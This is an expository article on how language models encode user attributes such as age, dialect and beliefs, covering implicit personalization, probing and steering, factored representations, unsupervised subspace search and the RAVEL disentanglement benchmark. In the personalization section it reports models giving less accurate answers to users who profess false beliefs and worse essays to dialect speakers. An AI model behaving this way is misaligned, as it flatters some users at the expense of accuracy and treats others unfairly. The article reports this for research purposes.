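# Separating user-specific influences in the representations of language models

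## What it means to separate a user's influence

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything in the input, including the request, its phrasing and the earlier conversation. Two people who ask for the same thing can therefore receive different answers. Researchers study whether a trained model encodes these influences in distinct parts of its internal state, so that an engineer could measure or change one without affecting the others. A *factor* is one source of this variation, such as the user's age, writing style or conversation topic. A *factored representation* gives each factor its own part of the internal state instead of using a joint code for every combination.

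Suppose two users ask what color a football is. The first spells the word "color", writes in full sentences and has been planning a Thanksgiving party earlier in the conversation. The second spells it "colour", types in lower case without punctuation and has been asking about a school sports day in Leeds. The model may answer "brown" to the first and "black and white" to the second because it has inferred where they live. It may be formal with the first and casual with the second because it matches their writing. It may add a remark about party decorations, or about buying a ball for a child, because of the earlier conversation. These differences have separate causes, but the cues overlap. Spelling is part of a user's writing style, and the Thanksgiving party is part of the earlier conversation, but both are also evidence of where the user lives.

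### Implicit personalization

The football question comes from Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, proposed the term *implicit personalization* for cases where a model guesses a user's background from the wording of a question and fits its answer to that guess. The term covers adaptation to indirect cues, such as the spelling "color", but not to explicit statements, such as "I am American". Earlier researchers had studied the same behavior under other names, some as useful demographic adaptation, others as bias or as sycophancy (flattering the user at the expense of accuracy).

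In the causal graph that Jin and colleagues drew, the input fixes the meaning of the request and may also produce an inferred background $B$, and both can feed the response $Y$. Implicit personalization occurs if, for some pair of backgrounds,

$$P(Y \mid do(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid do(B=b_1)),$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the variable instead of merely observing it. They could not set $B$ directly, because they had no way to locate it inside the model. Their substitute was to rewrite each prompt in the style of another background, keep its meaning, and compare the paired responses statistically.

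They applied this test to three situations, and whether the behavior is good or bad depends on the situation. Answering a British user with British facts is helpful, and all seven models they tested adapted to the user's spelling and vocabulary. Writing a worse essay because the prompt is in African-American English or a second-language learner's English would be unfair. The paper reports this effect only for Alpaca, an early open model, but its table lists p-values under the stated threshold of 0.017 for at least one pair of dialects in six of the seven models, so the finding of no effect in the other models deserves caution. In the third situation, a user professed a true or false belief (that the earth is round, or flat) and then asked about something else, such as vaccines and autism. GPT-4 answered correctly 88.7% of the time for users with true beliefs and about 7 points less often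 for users with false ones. Users with false beliefs may well be pleased with the answers they get, to the detriment of everyone else.

Jin and colleagues suggest judging each case by whether the tailored answer does more good than the plain one, whether using the user's background breaks a law (on discrimination or privacy, say), and whether people would accept the practice if they knew of it. A later benchmark, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), treats implicit personalization as a skill to improve. Models reached 48.9% accuracy when a user's preferences fitted common stereotypes but 33.0% when they contradicted them, so some of the apparent attention to individuals is probably guesswork based on their group. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) collects evidence of stereotyped responses by inferred race, income, gender and age, and raises the concern that implicit profiling could be used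 to persuade people. How inferred attributes affect users over time remains largely unstudied. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal experiment, covered only attributes stated in the system prompt and identifies inferred attributes as an important gap.

### Activations and the operations on them

Finding $B$ inside a model requires some vocabulary. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is an *activation*, $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$; in Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096. The *residual stream* is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to:

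$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F_l(h^{(l)}, \ldots),$$

where $F_l$ is the contribution of layer $l$ and the dots stand for the activations of earlier tokens. Since layers add to the stream, information about a user that enters early can persist to the end.

A *direction* is a unit vector $v$ in this space, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ is the reading of $h$ along it. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction and that this reading measures how strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes it as the basis of most steering methods. A *subspace* is the set of all linear combinations of several directions. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the part of $h$ inside it is $VV^\top h$. Age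 might need one direction, while a factor with many values, such as occupation, might need several.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a factor from activations:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels. For a yes-or-no factor, $\hat{y}$ is the log-odds of "yes".

*Steering* adds a vector during generation, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter chooses:

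$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

*Directional ablation* subtracts the component along a direction, so that the reading there becomes zero:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Projecting out a whole subspace gives $h' = (I - VV^\top)h$. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses this kind of projection to split the activation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement, which should hold everything else. Linear erasure has the stricter goal of preventing any linear probe from recovering the factor. Interchange interventions replace part of an activation with the value it takes on another input.

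All of this assumes that the factor is represented linearly, and it may not be. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also describe an experiment on a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The researchers' first choice of categories did not match the ones the network had learned. The same could happen with a user attribute if, for example, an investigator probes for age in years but the model distinguishes students from parents. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation makes sense only for a specified model, location, feature and dataset.

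### Reading, adjusting and auditing

People may want to separate a user's influence for different reasons. *Reading* a factor such as age means recovering its value from the activations, for example by detecting that the model represents the user as over sixty. *Adjusting* it means changing that value while keeping the request the same, for example so that the model answers as it would answer a thirty-year-old. *Auditing* it means finding out whether and how much it affects outputs in ordinary use.

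Reading a representation accurately with a probe does not guarantee control over the model's output, because a probe tests only whether the representation has formed. Lee and colleagues distinguish a representation's formation, in which the input leaves a decodable trace in the activation, from its use, in which later layers draw on that trace to produce the output.

The direction that detects a property can be very different from the one that controls it. Galeone (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, trained a detector for whether an entity named in a prompt really exists. It separated the two classes perfectly, but its direction had a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, with the direction that made the model refuse to answer. The gap depends on the behavior, since a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks.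 In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along probe directions that detected hallucinations corrected none of them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies the emphasis a text places on particular values, reports cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 between the directions that detected an emphasis and those that produced it. The paper explains that a probe's weights are perpendicular to the boundary that best separates two classes, whereas the directions that worked for steering record how the average activation shifts when the model writes in the desired way, so the two need not agree.

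Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more detailed account of when a direction $v$ has an effect. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small step along $v$, the change in that probability is approximately a product of three terms:

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv).$$

Here $J$ converts changes in the activation into changes in the model's scores for each possible next token, $r_c$ marks the tokens that express the concept, and $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation under the model's current output probabilities $p$. The first term, capacity, is small if later layers are insensitive to $v$. The second, responsiveness, is small if the context makes the concept's tokens very unlikely. The third, alignment, is negative if the step moves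 probability away from those tokens.

Across 50 concepts and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The direction that best promoted a given concept also changed with the context. So a vector for "older user" might work in a conversation about pensions but have no effect, or the opposite effect, in one about sorting algorithms.

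Restricting probes to high-capacity directions closes part of the gap. When Shafran and Geva did this, steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Successful adjustment does not amount to an audit, because steering shows that outputs respond to a vector whose size the experimenter chose. The cues in a real conversation may never move the activation that far. An audit needs contrasts of the size that occurs in real conversations, such as the rewritten prompts of Jin and colleagues or the matched dialogues in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which differ only in whether they contain implicit demographic cues. But an audit of outputs can show that the factor matters without showing where it is represented in the network, and so without providing a way to read or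 adjust it.

### Three meanings of "independence"

Papers on separation often call two factors independent, a word that covers three properties that can hold or fail separately. Two factors, such as a user's age and the topic, are *statistically independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other in the data, so $P(\text{age}, \text{topic}) = P(\text{age})\,P(\text{topic})$. They are *geometrically orthogonal* if the directions $u$ and $v$ that represent them satisfy $u \cdot v = 0$. They are *causally isolated* if intervening to change one doesn't change behavior tied to the other.

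The geometry is the easiest to work through. Let $u$ be a unit direction for age and $v$ one for formality, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Adding 2 units along $u$ changes the formality reading as well:

$$v \cdot (h + 2u) = v \cdot h + 2(0.3) = v \cdot h + 0.6.$$

An engineer can avoid the side effect by steering along $u - 0.3v$ instead. This leaves the formality reading unchanged, because $v \cdot (u - 0.3v) = 0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, and raises the age reading by 1.82 rather than 2.

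Orthogonal directions can carry correlated values. Let $u$ be a direction for formality and $v$ a direction for age group, with $u \cdot v = 0$. Suppose that each user's activation has a reading of $+1$ or $-1$ on each direction, with both values equally common and the signs matching for 80% of users. The correlation between the readings is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Steering along $u$ leaves the reading on $v$ unchanged, but a probe given only the formality reading could still predict the age group correctly for 80% of users. Even uncorrelated readings can be statistically dependent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives the example of activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, where a reading of 0.9 on one direction confines the reading on any perpendicular direction to between about $-0.44$ and $0.44$. The paper's general result is that orthogonality gives no information about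 statistical dependence, and vice versa.

Trained networks do seem to end up in this position. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trained models on simulated data in which the concepts depended on one another. Given enough dimensions, the directions for different concepts still came out nearly orthogonal, and the same pattern appeared in LLaMA-2. Chance is another reason a cosine near zero is weak evidence, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

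The angle between two concept directions also depends on the choice of inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training does not fix the ordinary dot product between these directions. The model's final scores are dot products between a context vector $\lambda$ and a vector $\gamma$ for each token. Replacing $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every prediction the same but can change the angles between directions. Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product" under which concepts that can vary independently of each other have orthogonal directions. As Lee and colleagues note, the theory covers only the last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

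Causal isolation has a formal statement too. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), following Park and colleagues, requires of a direction $v$ that

$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha v) = \Pr(z \mid \ell)$$

for every $\alpha > 0$, every context vector $\ell$ and every attribute $z$ that is causally separable from the one $v$ represents. The restriction to separable attributes matters for users. If an engineer changes the inferred country and the model switches from dollars to pounds, that is part of the intended change. *Leakage* is an unintended change in some other factor, such as the model also starting to assume that the user is older.

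Orthogonality does not prevent leakage, because later layers can combine orthogonal directions. Suppose the model's use of formal wording depends on the score $v \cdot h + 0.5\,(u \cdot h)$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular. Adding 2 units along $u$ raises that score by 1 but leaves $v \cdot h$ unchanged.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, observed something close to this in real networks. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and used sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express an activation as a large set of features, few of them active at once) to find a feature for each concept. Most features responded to a single concept, according to the usual correlational scores. They then steered each feature and computed its selectivity, the size of the intended change divided by the summed size of the changes in all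 the other concepts. Average selectivity lay between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data; a value below 1 means that the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. Some features scored higher, up to 1.29, so selective control was possible for a few concepts. Because the sum covers many concept values, a low score can also reflect many small disturbances. Yet the features barely interacted, since steering two at once had almost exactly the effect of adding their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or higher). Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that the features act on disjoint subspaces.

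The experiments used small models (Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B) and sentences from an artificial grammar, and they measured effects with a probe on the final layer instead of in generated text. It is therefore unclear how often leakage of this size occurs in a deployed assistant. The pattern of side effects changed little when the correlation between two concepts in the autoencoders' training data was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that less correlated data alone would not have removed them.

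## Transformers trained on data with known factors

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind ordinary text, so when researchers fail to separate two factors in a trained model, the cause may be the model, the search method or a poor choice of factors. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers learn factored representations* by generating their training data from processes they had designed. This let them calculate what an ideal predictor would need to track and compare it with the trained network's activations.

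### Two ways to encode a belief

Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the experiments, that every user is either young or older and either a novice or an expert. After the opening message, a model's best estimate gives probability 0.5 to a young novice and 0.5 to an older expert. A joint code stores a probability for each of the four combinations, here 0.5 for these two and 0 for the others. A factored code stores only the two marginal probabilities, 0.5 for "young" and 0.5 for "novice". Multiplying these marginals gives 0.25 for every combination, which loses the correlation. If the user then mentions her retirement, indicating that she is older, the joint code implies that she is an expert, while the factored code still gives even odds.

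To state this in general, Shai and colleagues treat a stream of tokens as the output of a hidden process whose state changes from token to token. The process has an initial row vector $\eta^{(\varnothing)}$ and a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token $x$. In the ordinary case, a hidden Markov model, the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that a process in state $s$ emits $x$ and moves to state $s'$. After a context $x_1, \ldots, x_\ell$, the *predictive vector* is

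$$\eta^{(x_{1:\ell})} = \frac{\eta^{(\varnothing)}\,T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)}}{\eta^{(\varnothing)}\,T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\,\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the division makes the entries sum to 1. For a hidden Markov model, this is the probability of each hidden state given the context, often called a belief. It contains everything the context reveals about future tokens.

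Now let the process consist of $N$ factors, where factor $n$ has a $d_n$-dimensional state. The factors are *conditionally independent* if the matrix for every token is a tensor product:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

Each entry for a combination of states is then a product of one term per factor, so an observer who knows the token can update their belief about each factor separately.

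The two codes correspond to two geometries, which need different numbers of dimensions:

$$\text{joint: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1, \qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1).$$

The joint geometry represents the whole predictive vector. The factored geometry represents each factor's predictive vector in a subspace orthogonal to the others. With ten three-state factors, the joint geometry needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored one needs 20.

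If the initial belief is a product of separate beliefs and the factors are conditionally independent, the belief remains a product after every token. The factored code then loses nothing. In other cases it loses the correlation between the factors, which Shai and colleagues measure as the relative entropy between the true belief and the product of its marginals,

$$C[\eta] = D\!\left[\eta \,\Big\|\, \eta_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes \eta_N\right].$$

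For two factors this is their mutual information. In the example of the young novice and the older expert, it is one bit.

The joint and factored geometries differ even when the factored code is lossless. Two binary factors give four joint states, and the possible distributions over those states fill a tetrahedron. Beliefs that treat the factors as independent form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron that spans three dimensions. In the factored geometry, the same beliefs fill a flat square. Counting the dimensions that activations occupy can therefore show which geometry a network has learned.

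### Five independent factors

The experiments used five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Three were copies of Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three possible outputs. The other two were copies of Bloch Walk, a process with four possible outputs that no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. At each step, the five outputs together determined a single token, an arbitrary integer. The $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations and a start marker made a vocabulary of 433 tokens. Nothing in the data indicated that a token such as 347 stood for five separate outputs. The joint geometry needed $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, compared with $5 \times 2 = 10$ for the factored one.

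Shai and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next token. The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and its training sequences were eight tokens long. Linear regression on its activations recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors. This result alone does not show which geometry the network uses, because a linear map can also extract the separate beliefs from a joint code.

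It took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the activations before training, and 11 after. The factored geometry predicts 10 and the joint geometry predicts 135. The main network's residual stream has only 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint code, so the network could not have learned one. But networks with 480 dimensions, which is enough for a joint code, also learned the factored form. Longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made little difference.

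To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied the outputs of one factor while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. This count cannot show that the subspaces are orthogonal, since two lines can span a plane without being perpendicular. The researchers also measured the overlap between each pair as an average squared cosine. The subspaces were approximately orthogonal, and their overlap fell markedly over training for all ten pairs, though only in the two strongest directions of each factor.

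The separation was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 directions of appreciable size, the number needed to represent the five outputs separately, with two dimensions for each three-valued output and three for each four-valued one. Older recurrent networks also tended to represent the outputs separately, but less sharply. A recurrent network with 64 dimensions needed about 16 to reach the 95% threshold.

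### Dependent factors and noisy tokens

In a second dataset, the factors formed a chain in which the output of one process selected the parameters of the next. Beliefs about the factors now varied together across contexts, but the matrices kept their tensor-product form, and the network again settled at 10 dimensions. A factored representation can therefore be lossless even when the factors are statistically dependent in the training data, as long as they are uncorrelated in the belief given each context.

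The remaining experiments broke this condition by using a noisy channel, which replaced each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. A genuine token carries information about all five factors and a random one carries none, but an observer cannot tell which kind a given token is. This shared uncertainty correlates the observer's beliefs about the factors, so the factored code loses information. Something similar happens when a user sends a paragraph that may have been copied from elsewhere, because its wording is evidence of the user's age, education and country only if the user wrote it.

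Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even where a factored code predicted clearly worse than a joint one. Up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the final representation stayed close to the noiseless one. At 0.1 and above, the representations gradually spread into more dimensions as further training reduced the networks' errors. At the highest levels, the final representation clearly departed from the factored form, although the distribution of its variance still resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

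The paper interprets this sequence as an inductive bias, a tendency of the architecture to prefer factored solutions even when they are less accurate. The early collapse under heavy noise is the best evidence for this. The stability under light noise is weaker evidence, because a factored code then loses little accuracy. A more modest possible explanation is that gradient descent simply learns the largest regularities first and the correlations afterwards, since the separate beliefs account for most of what is predictable. The analysis may also miss correlations between factors, because these could occupy low-variance directions that the 95% threshold leaves out.

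### What changes when the factors are user attributes

Shai and colleagues say it is plausible that their hypothesis extends to larger models. They argue that a frontier model has so much to represent that it must use the exponential saving from factoring. Factoring does provide that saving, but it can lose information when the factors are correlated, as user attributes are in text.

In a less extreme version of the earlier invented example, most young users are novices and most older users are experts. A message contains slang that young people use twice as often as older people, regardless of expertise.

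| User | Before the slang | After the slang |
|---|---|---|
| Young novice | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Young expert | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Older novice | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Older expert | 0.40 | 0.27 |

When the user writes slang, the probability that she is a novice rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because slang suggests youth and youth suggests inexperience. A code that updates age and expertise separately would leave this probability at 0.5. The code could compensate by counting slang as direct evidence of inexperience, but it would then overestimate the probability for a user who had already stated her age, since her slang is no further evidence about her expertise.

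The matrices in this example have tensor-product form, so the loss comes from the correlated starting point. Shai and colleagues note that initially correlated beliefs generally approach a product as tokens accumulate, but this need not happen for attributes that stay fixed during a conversation. The odds ratio in the table, $(0.40 \times 0.40)/(0.10 \times 0.10) = 16$, is the same before and after the slang, and no evidence that bears on age or expertise separately can change it. The correlation stops mattering only when the conversation settles one of the attributes, because a belief that is certain about age is automatically a product. The factored code's loss is therefore largest early in a conversation, when the model has only a few indirect cues.

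A model could also factor the same population into age and whether the user's expertise is typical for that age. In the table, 80% of users in each age group are typical, so these two variables start out independent, and slang changes only the belief about age. A researcher looking for a separate "expertise" subspace would not find one, even though the representation might be perfectly factored. The drawback is that technical vocabulary, a cue to expertise, would now be evidence about both variables jointly. The choice of factors may therefore not be unique, which is also a problem for attempts to split preferences into shared dimensions and personal weights.

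The synthetic data were also unusually favourable because every combination of outputs had its own token, so each token revealed one output from every factor, which words rarely do. The experiments measured only geometry. Shai and colleagues suggest that orthogonal subspaces would permit precise interventions, but they did not change one factor's subspace and check the predictions about the others. Tests on combined demographic cues, such as those in film recommendation, come closer to the case where factors are correlated.

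### Searching real models for independent subspaces

In a real language model nobody can calculate the correct subspaces in advance. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, introduced a way to search for them without labels, called neighbor distance minimization (NDM). It rotates the activation space with an orthogonal matrix $R$ and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, each of which is a candidate subspace. Within each block, NDM finds the nearest neighbor of every activation and adjusts $R$ to make the distances smaller:

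$$\min_R \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\!\left(\hat h_n^{(s)}, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right), \qquad R^\top R = I.$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbor there.

To see why this might work, suppose one block encodes only the previous token. Many activations share the same previous token, so each has close neighbors in that block. If the block also encoded the topic, a close neighbor would have to match on both, and typical distances would grow. Short distances indicate low entropy within each block. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so reducing the entropy of the blocks also reduces the statistical dependence between them. During training, NDM estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks and merges those that remain too dependent.

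Huang and Hahn first tried the method on toy networks with known groups of features. With 40 features in two groups, it recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. With 400 features in four groups, it returned five subspaces instead of four, though the result was close to the truth.

Huang and Hahn then applied the method to GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had traced how particular pieces of information travel between layers. They ran five tests of whether each piece of information lay in a single subspace. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a prompt containing 1701. Replacing the contents of one subspace, which had 64 of the layer's 768 dimensions, reduced the probability of a valid year by 0.297. The next largest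 reduction was 0.054.

Huang and Hahn summarized this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. NDM averaged 0.71 across the tests. The best alternative, which grouped features from sparse autoencoders, averaged 0.56, and a random rotation averaged 0.21. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because they chose the best of 24 settings on these same tests. Scores for the settings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, but 22 of them exceeded 0.56. With the best settings, the score fell to 0.61 when the activations came from OpenWebText, a collection resembling GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile.

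To interpret the subspaces, Huang and Hahn searched about 1.2 million activations for inputs that produced similar values in a given subspace, and looked for what those inputs had in common. In the fifth layer, five of the eleven subspaces encoded the most recent few tokens. Of the other six, one encoded repetition, one the previous token, one position and one the broader topic, while two had no clear interpretation. In a later layer, four of thirteen remained unexplained. Finding a separate topic subspace is encouraging for work on distinguishing what a conversation is about from who is taking part, but none of the tests involved user attributes.

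Huang and Hahn ran a different test on two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. The prompts stated something false, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize he had won. Qwen followed the prompt about 60% of the time and otherwise answered from memory. When Huang and Hahn altered one 256-dimensional subspace using a prompt with an invented name, which the model could know nothing about, Qwen always followed the prompt. Altering the same subspace using a prompt that disrupted only the earlier statement had no such effect, while altering a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of that statement. They caution that the mechanism is unknown, so these subspaces may carry supporting signals, such as whether a name has appeared before, rather than the knowledge itself.

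Other unsupervised methods make different assumptions. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis, which looks for single directions such that the activations' projections onto them are as statistically independent as possible. Manual annotation and controlled prompts linked these components to features such as syntax, phrase templates and discourse context. The components were competitive with sparse autoencoders in tests of whether a few directions suffice to predict a concept. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. NDM instead uses the same partition for every input, so it could miss an attribute that the model encodes differently in different contexts.

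NDM's merging step creates a separate difficulty for user attributes. Huang and Hahn did not try to separate a city's country from its continent, because the two share so much information that they doubted the model would store them separately, and NDM might merge them even if it did. The same could happen with age and occupation. NDM measures dependence between readings across many contexts, whereas the loss that Shai and colleagues calculated comes from correlation within a single belief. If a model's beliefs about each user's age and expertise have become certain, a factored code loses nothing, however strongly the two attributes correlate across users. NDM might still merge them and return one subspace where the model has two.

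## Measuring separation: the RAVEL benchmark

The earlier benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes both a city's country and its continent, which Huang and Hahn did not try to separate. The name stands for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models". The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For a city, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To do well, a method must find, for each attribute, a part of the activation that controls the model's answers about that attribute and no other.

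These entities are not users, but the same test could be applied to a user's age and education. A researcher would take the part of the activation that supposedly holds age in one conversation and insert it into another. Answers that depend on age should change, while answers that depend on education should stay the same. RAVEL measures success by the token the model produces, so it tests causal isolation directly instead of inferring it from angles between directions.

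### An interchange intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention uses two runs of the model. The first run, on a source prompt such as "Tokyo is a large city", is used only to record $h_{\text{Tokyo}}$, the activation at a chosen layer on the last token of the city's name.

The second run starts from a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of". When it reaches the same layer at the last token of "Paris", the researcher replaces the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace:

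$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + VV^\top\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

As before, $VV^\top$ projects onto the subspace. The remaining layers then run as usual on $h'$. If the subspace holds the continent, the model should answer "Asia" instead of "Europe".

That answer alone is weak evidence of separation, because replacing the entire activation might also produce it. So the researcher makes the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the subspace has separated continent from language, whereas "Japanese" would mean that the subspace carries both.

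The source prompt determines the new value, so unlike in steering, the value is always one that the model computes for some real input. The mixture of Paris and Tokyo activations may still be unlike any activation that ordinary text produces.

### The scores and their baseline

Write $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ for the token the model produces when the value of feature $F$ from source prompt $x'$ replaces its value in base prompt $x$. Let $E$ be the base entity, $E'$ the source entity and $A_E$ the correct value of attribute $A$ for $E$. The first score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the source's value:

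$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \Pr\left[\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\right].$$

The second score covers prompts $x^*$ that ask about the other attributes. It is the share of cases in which the answer stays correct for the base entity, averaged over those attributes:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\left[\mathrm{II}(F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\right].$$

The overall score is their mean:

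$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A, F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A, F)\right].$$

An intervention that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. One that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, and also scores 0.5. Subtracting this baseline gives

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause} - (1 - \mathrm{Iso})\right],$$

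which is positive only if the intervention changes the target more often than it disturbs the other attributes. A score of 0.6, for example, means a gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates.

In practice both baselines are slightly lower. Huang and colleagues kept prompts that Llama-2-7B mostly answered correctly, with average accuracies of 94% to 97% depending on the entity type. Changing nothing should therefore score about 48 out of 100. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40, because the model often gave neither the old answer nor the new one.

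### The methods compared

Each method has to find a feature for each attribute, and the methods differ mainly in how much they are told about the attributes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It uses no labels, so a linear classifier then picks the components that best predict each attribute.

A sparse autoencoder computes feature strengths $f$ from an activation $h$ and then reconstructs the activation from them:

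$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\right), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of $f$, which pushes most strengths to zero. This is meant to make each feature stand for one recognizable concept. The autoencoders in this comparison expanded 4,096 dimensions into 16,384 features, and a classifier again selected the features for each attribute. Unlike a rotation, an autoencoder loses some information, so an intervention through it can change the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

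The adversarial probe uses labels to search for a subspace whose removal would leave no linear probe able to recover the attribute.

The other methods train on interventions. Differential binary masking looks for a small set of individual neurons (here, single coordinates of the activation) whose replacement gives the desired answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a subspace, which may cut across all the neurons. It runs the interchange intervention with its current subspace, measures how far the model's output is from the source entity's value, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to reduce that loss. Nothing in this objective discourages it from changing other attributes as well. The multi-task form, MDAS, adds that pressure:

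$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*).$$

Each $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}$ term penalizes the model when its output departs from the base entity's value for another attribute. Multi-task masking adds the same terms to the loss used to train the neuron mask.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities absent from its training data and, separately, on new prompt wordings for familiar entities. These are the average Disentangle scores over the five entity types, in percent:

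| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The sparse autoencoders did about as well as an intervention that changes nothing, and in some cases they changed almost nothing. For the language of unseen cities, intervening on the autoencoder's features left other attributes unchanged 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5.0% of the time. The adversarial probe results show that an attribute can be easy to read from a model's representations but hard to control. A linear classifier at layer 7 recovered the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy, but replacing the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer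 about the continent in only 21% of cases.

MDAS was the best method, but its scores varied widely between entity types. It scored 73.4 on unseen cities and 49.5 on unseen verbs, where it almost never changed the target attribute. A verb's past tense or definition is nearly unique to that verb, so a subspace learned from other verbs transfers poorly.

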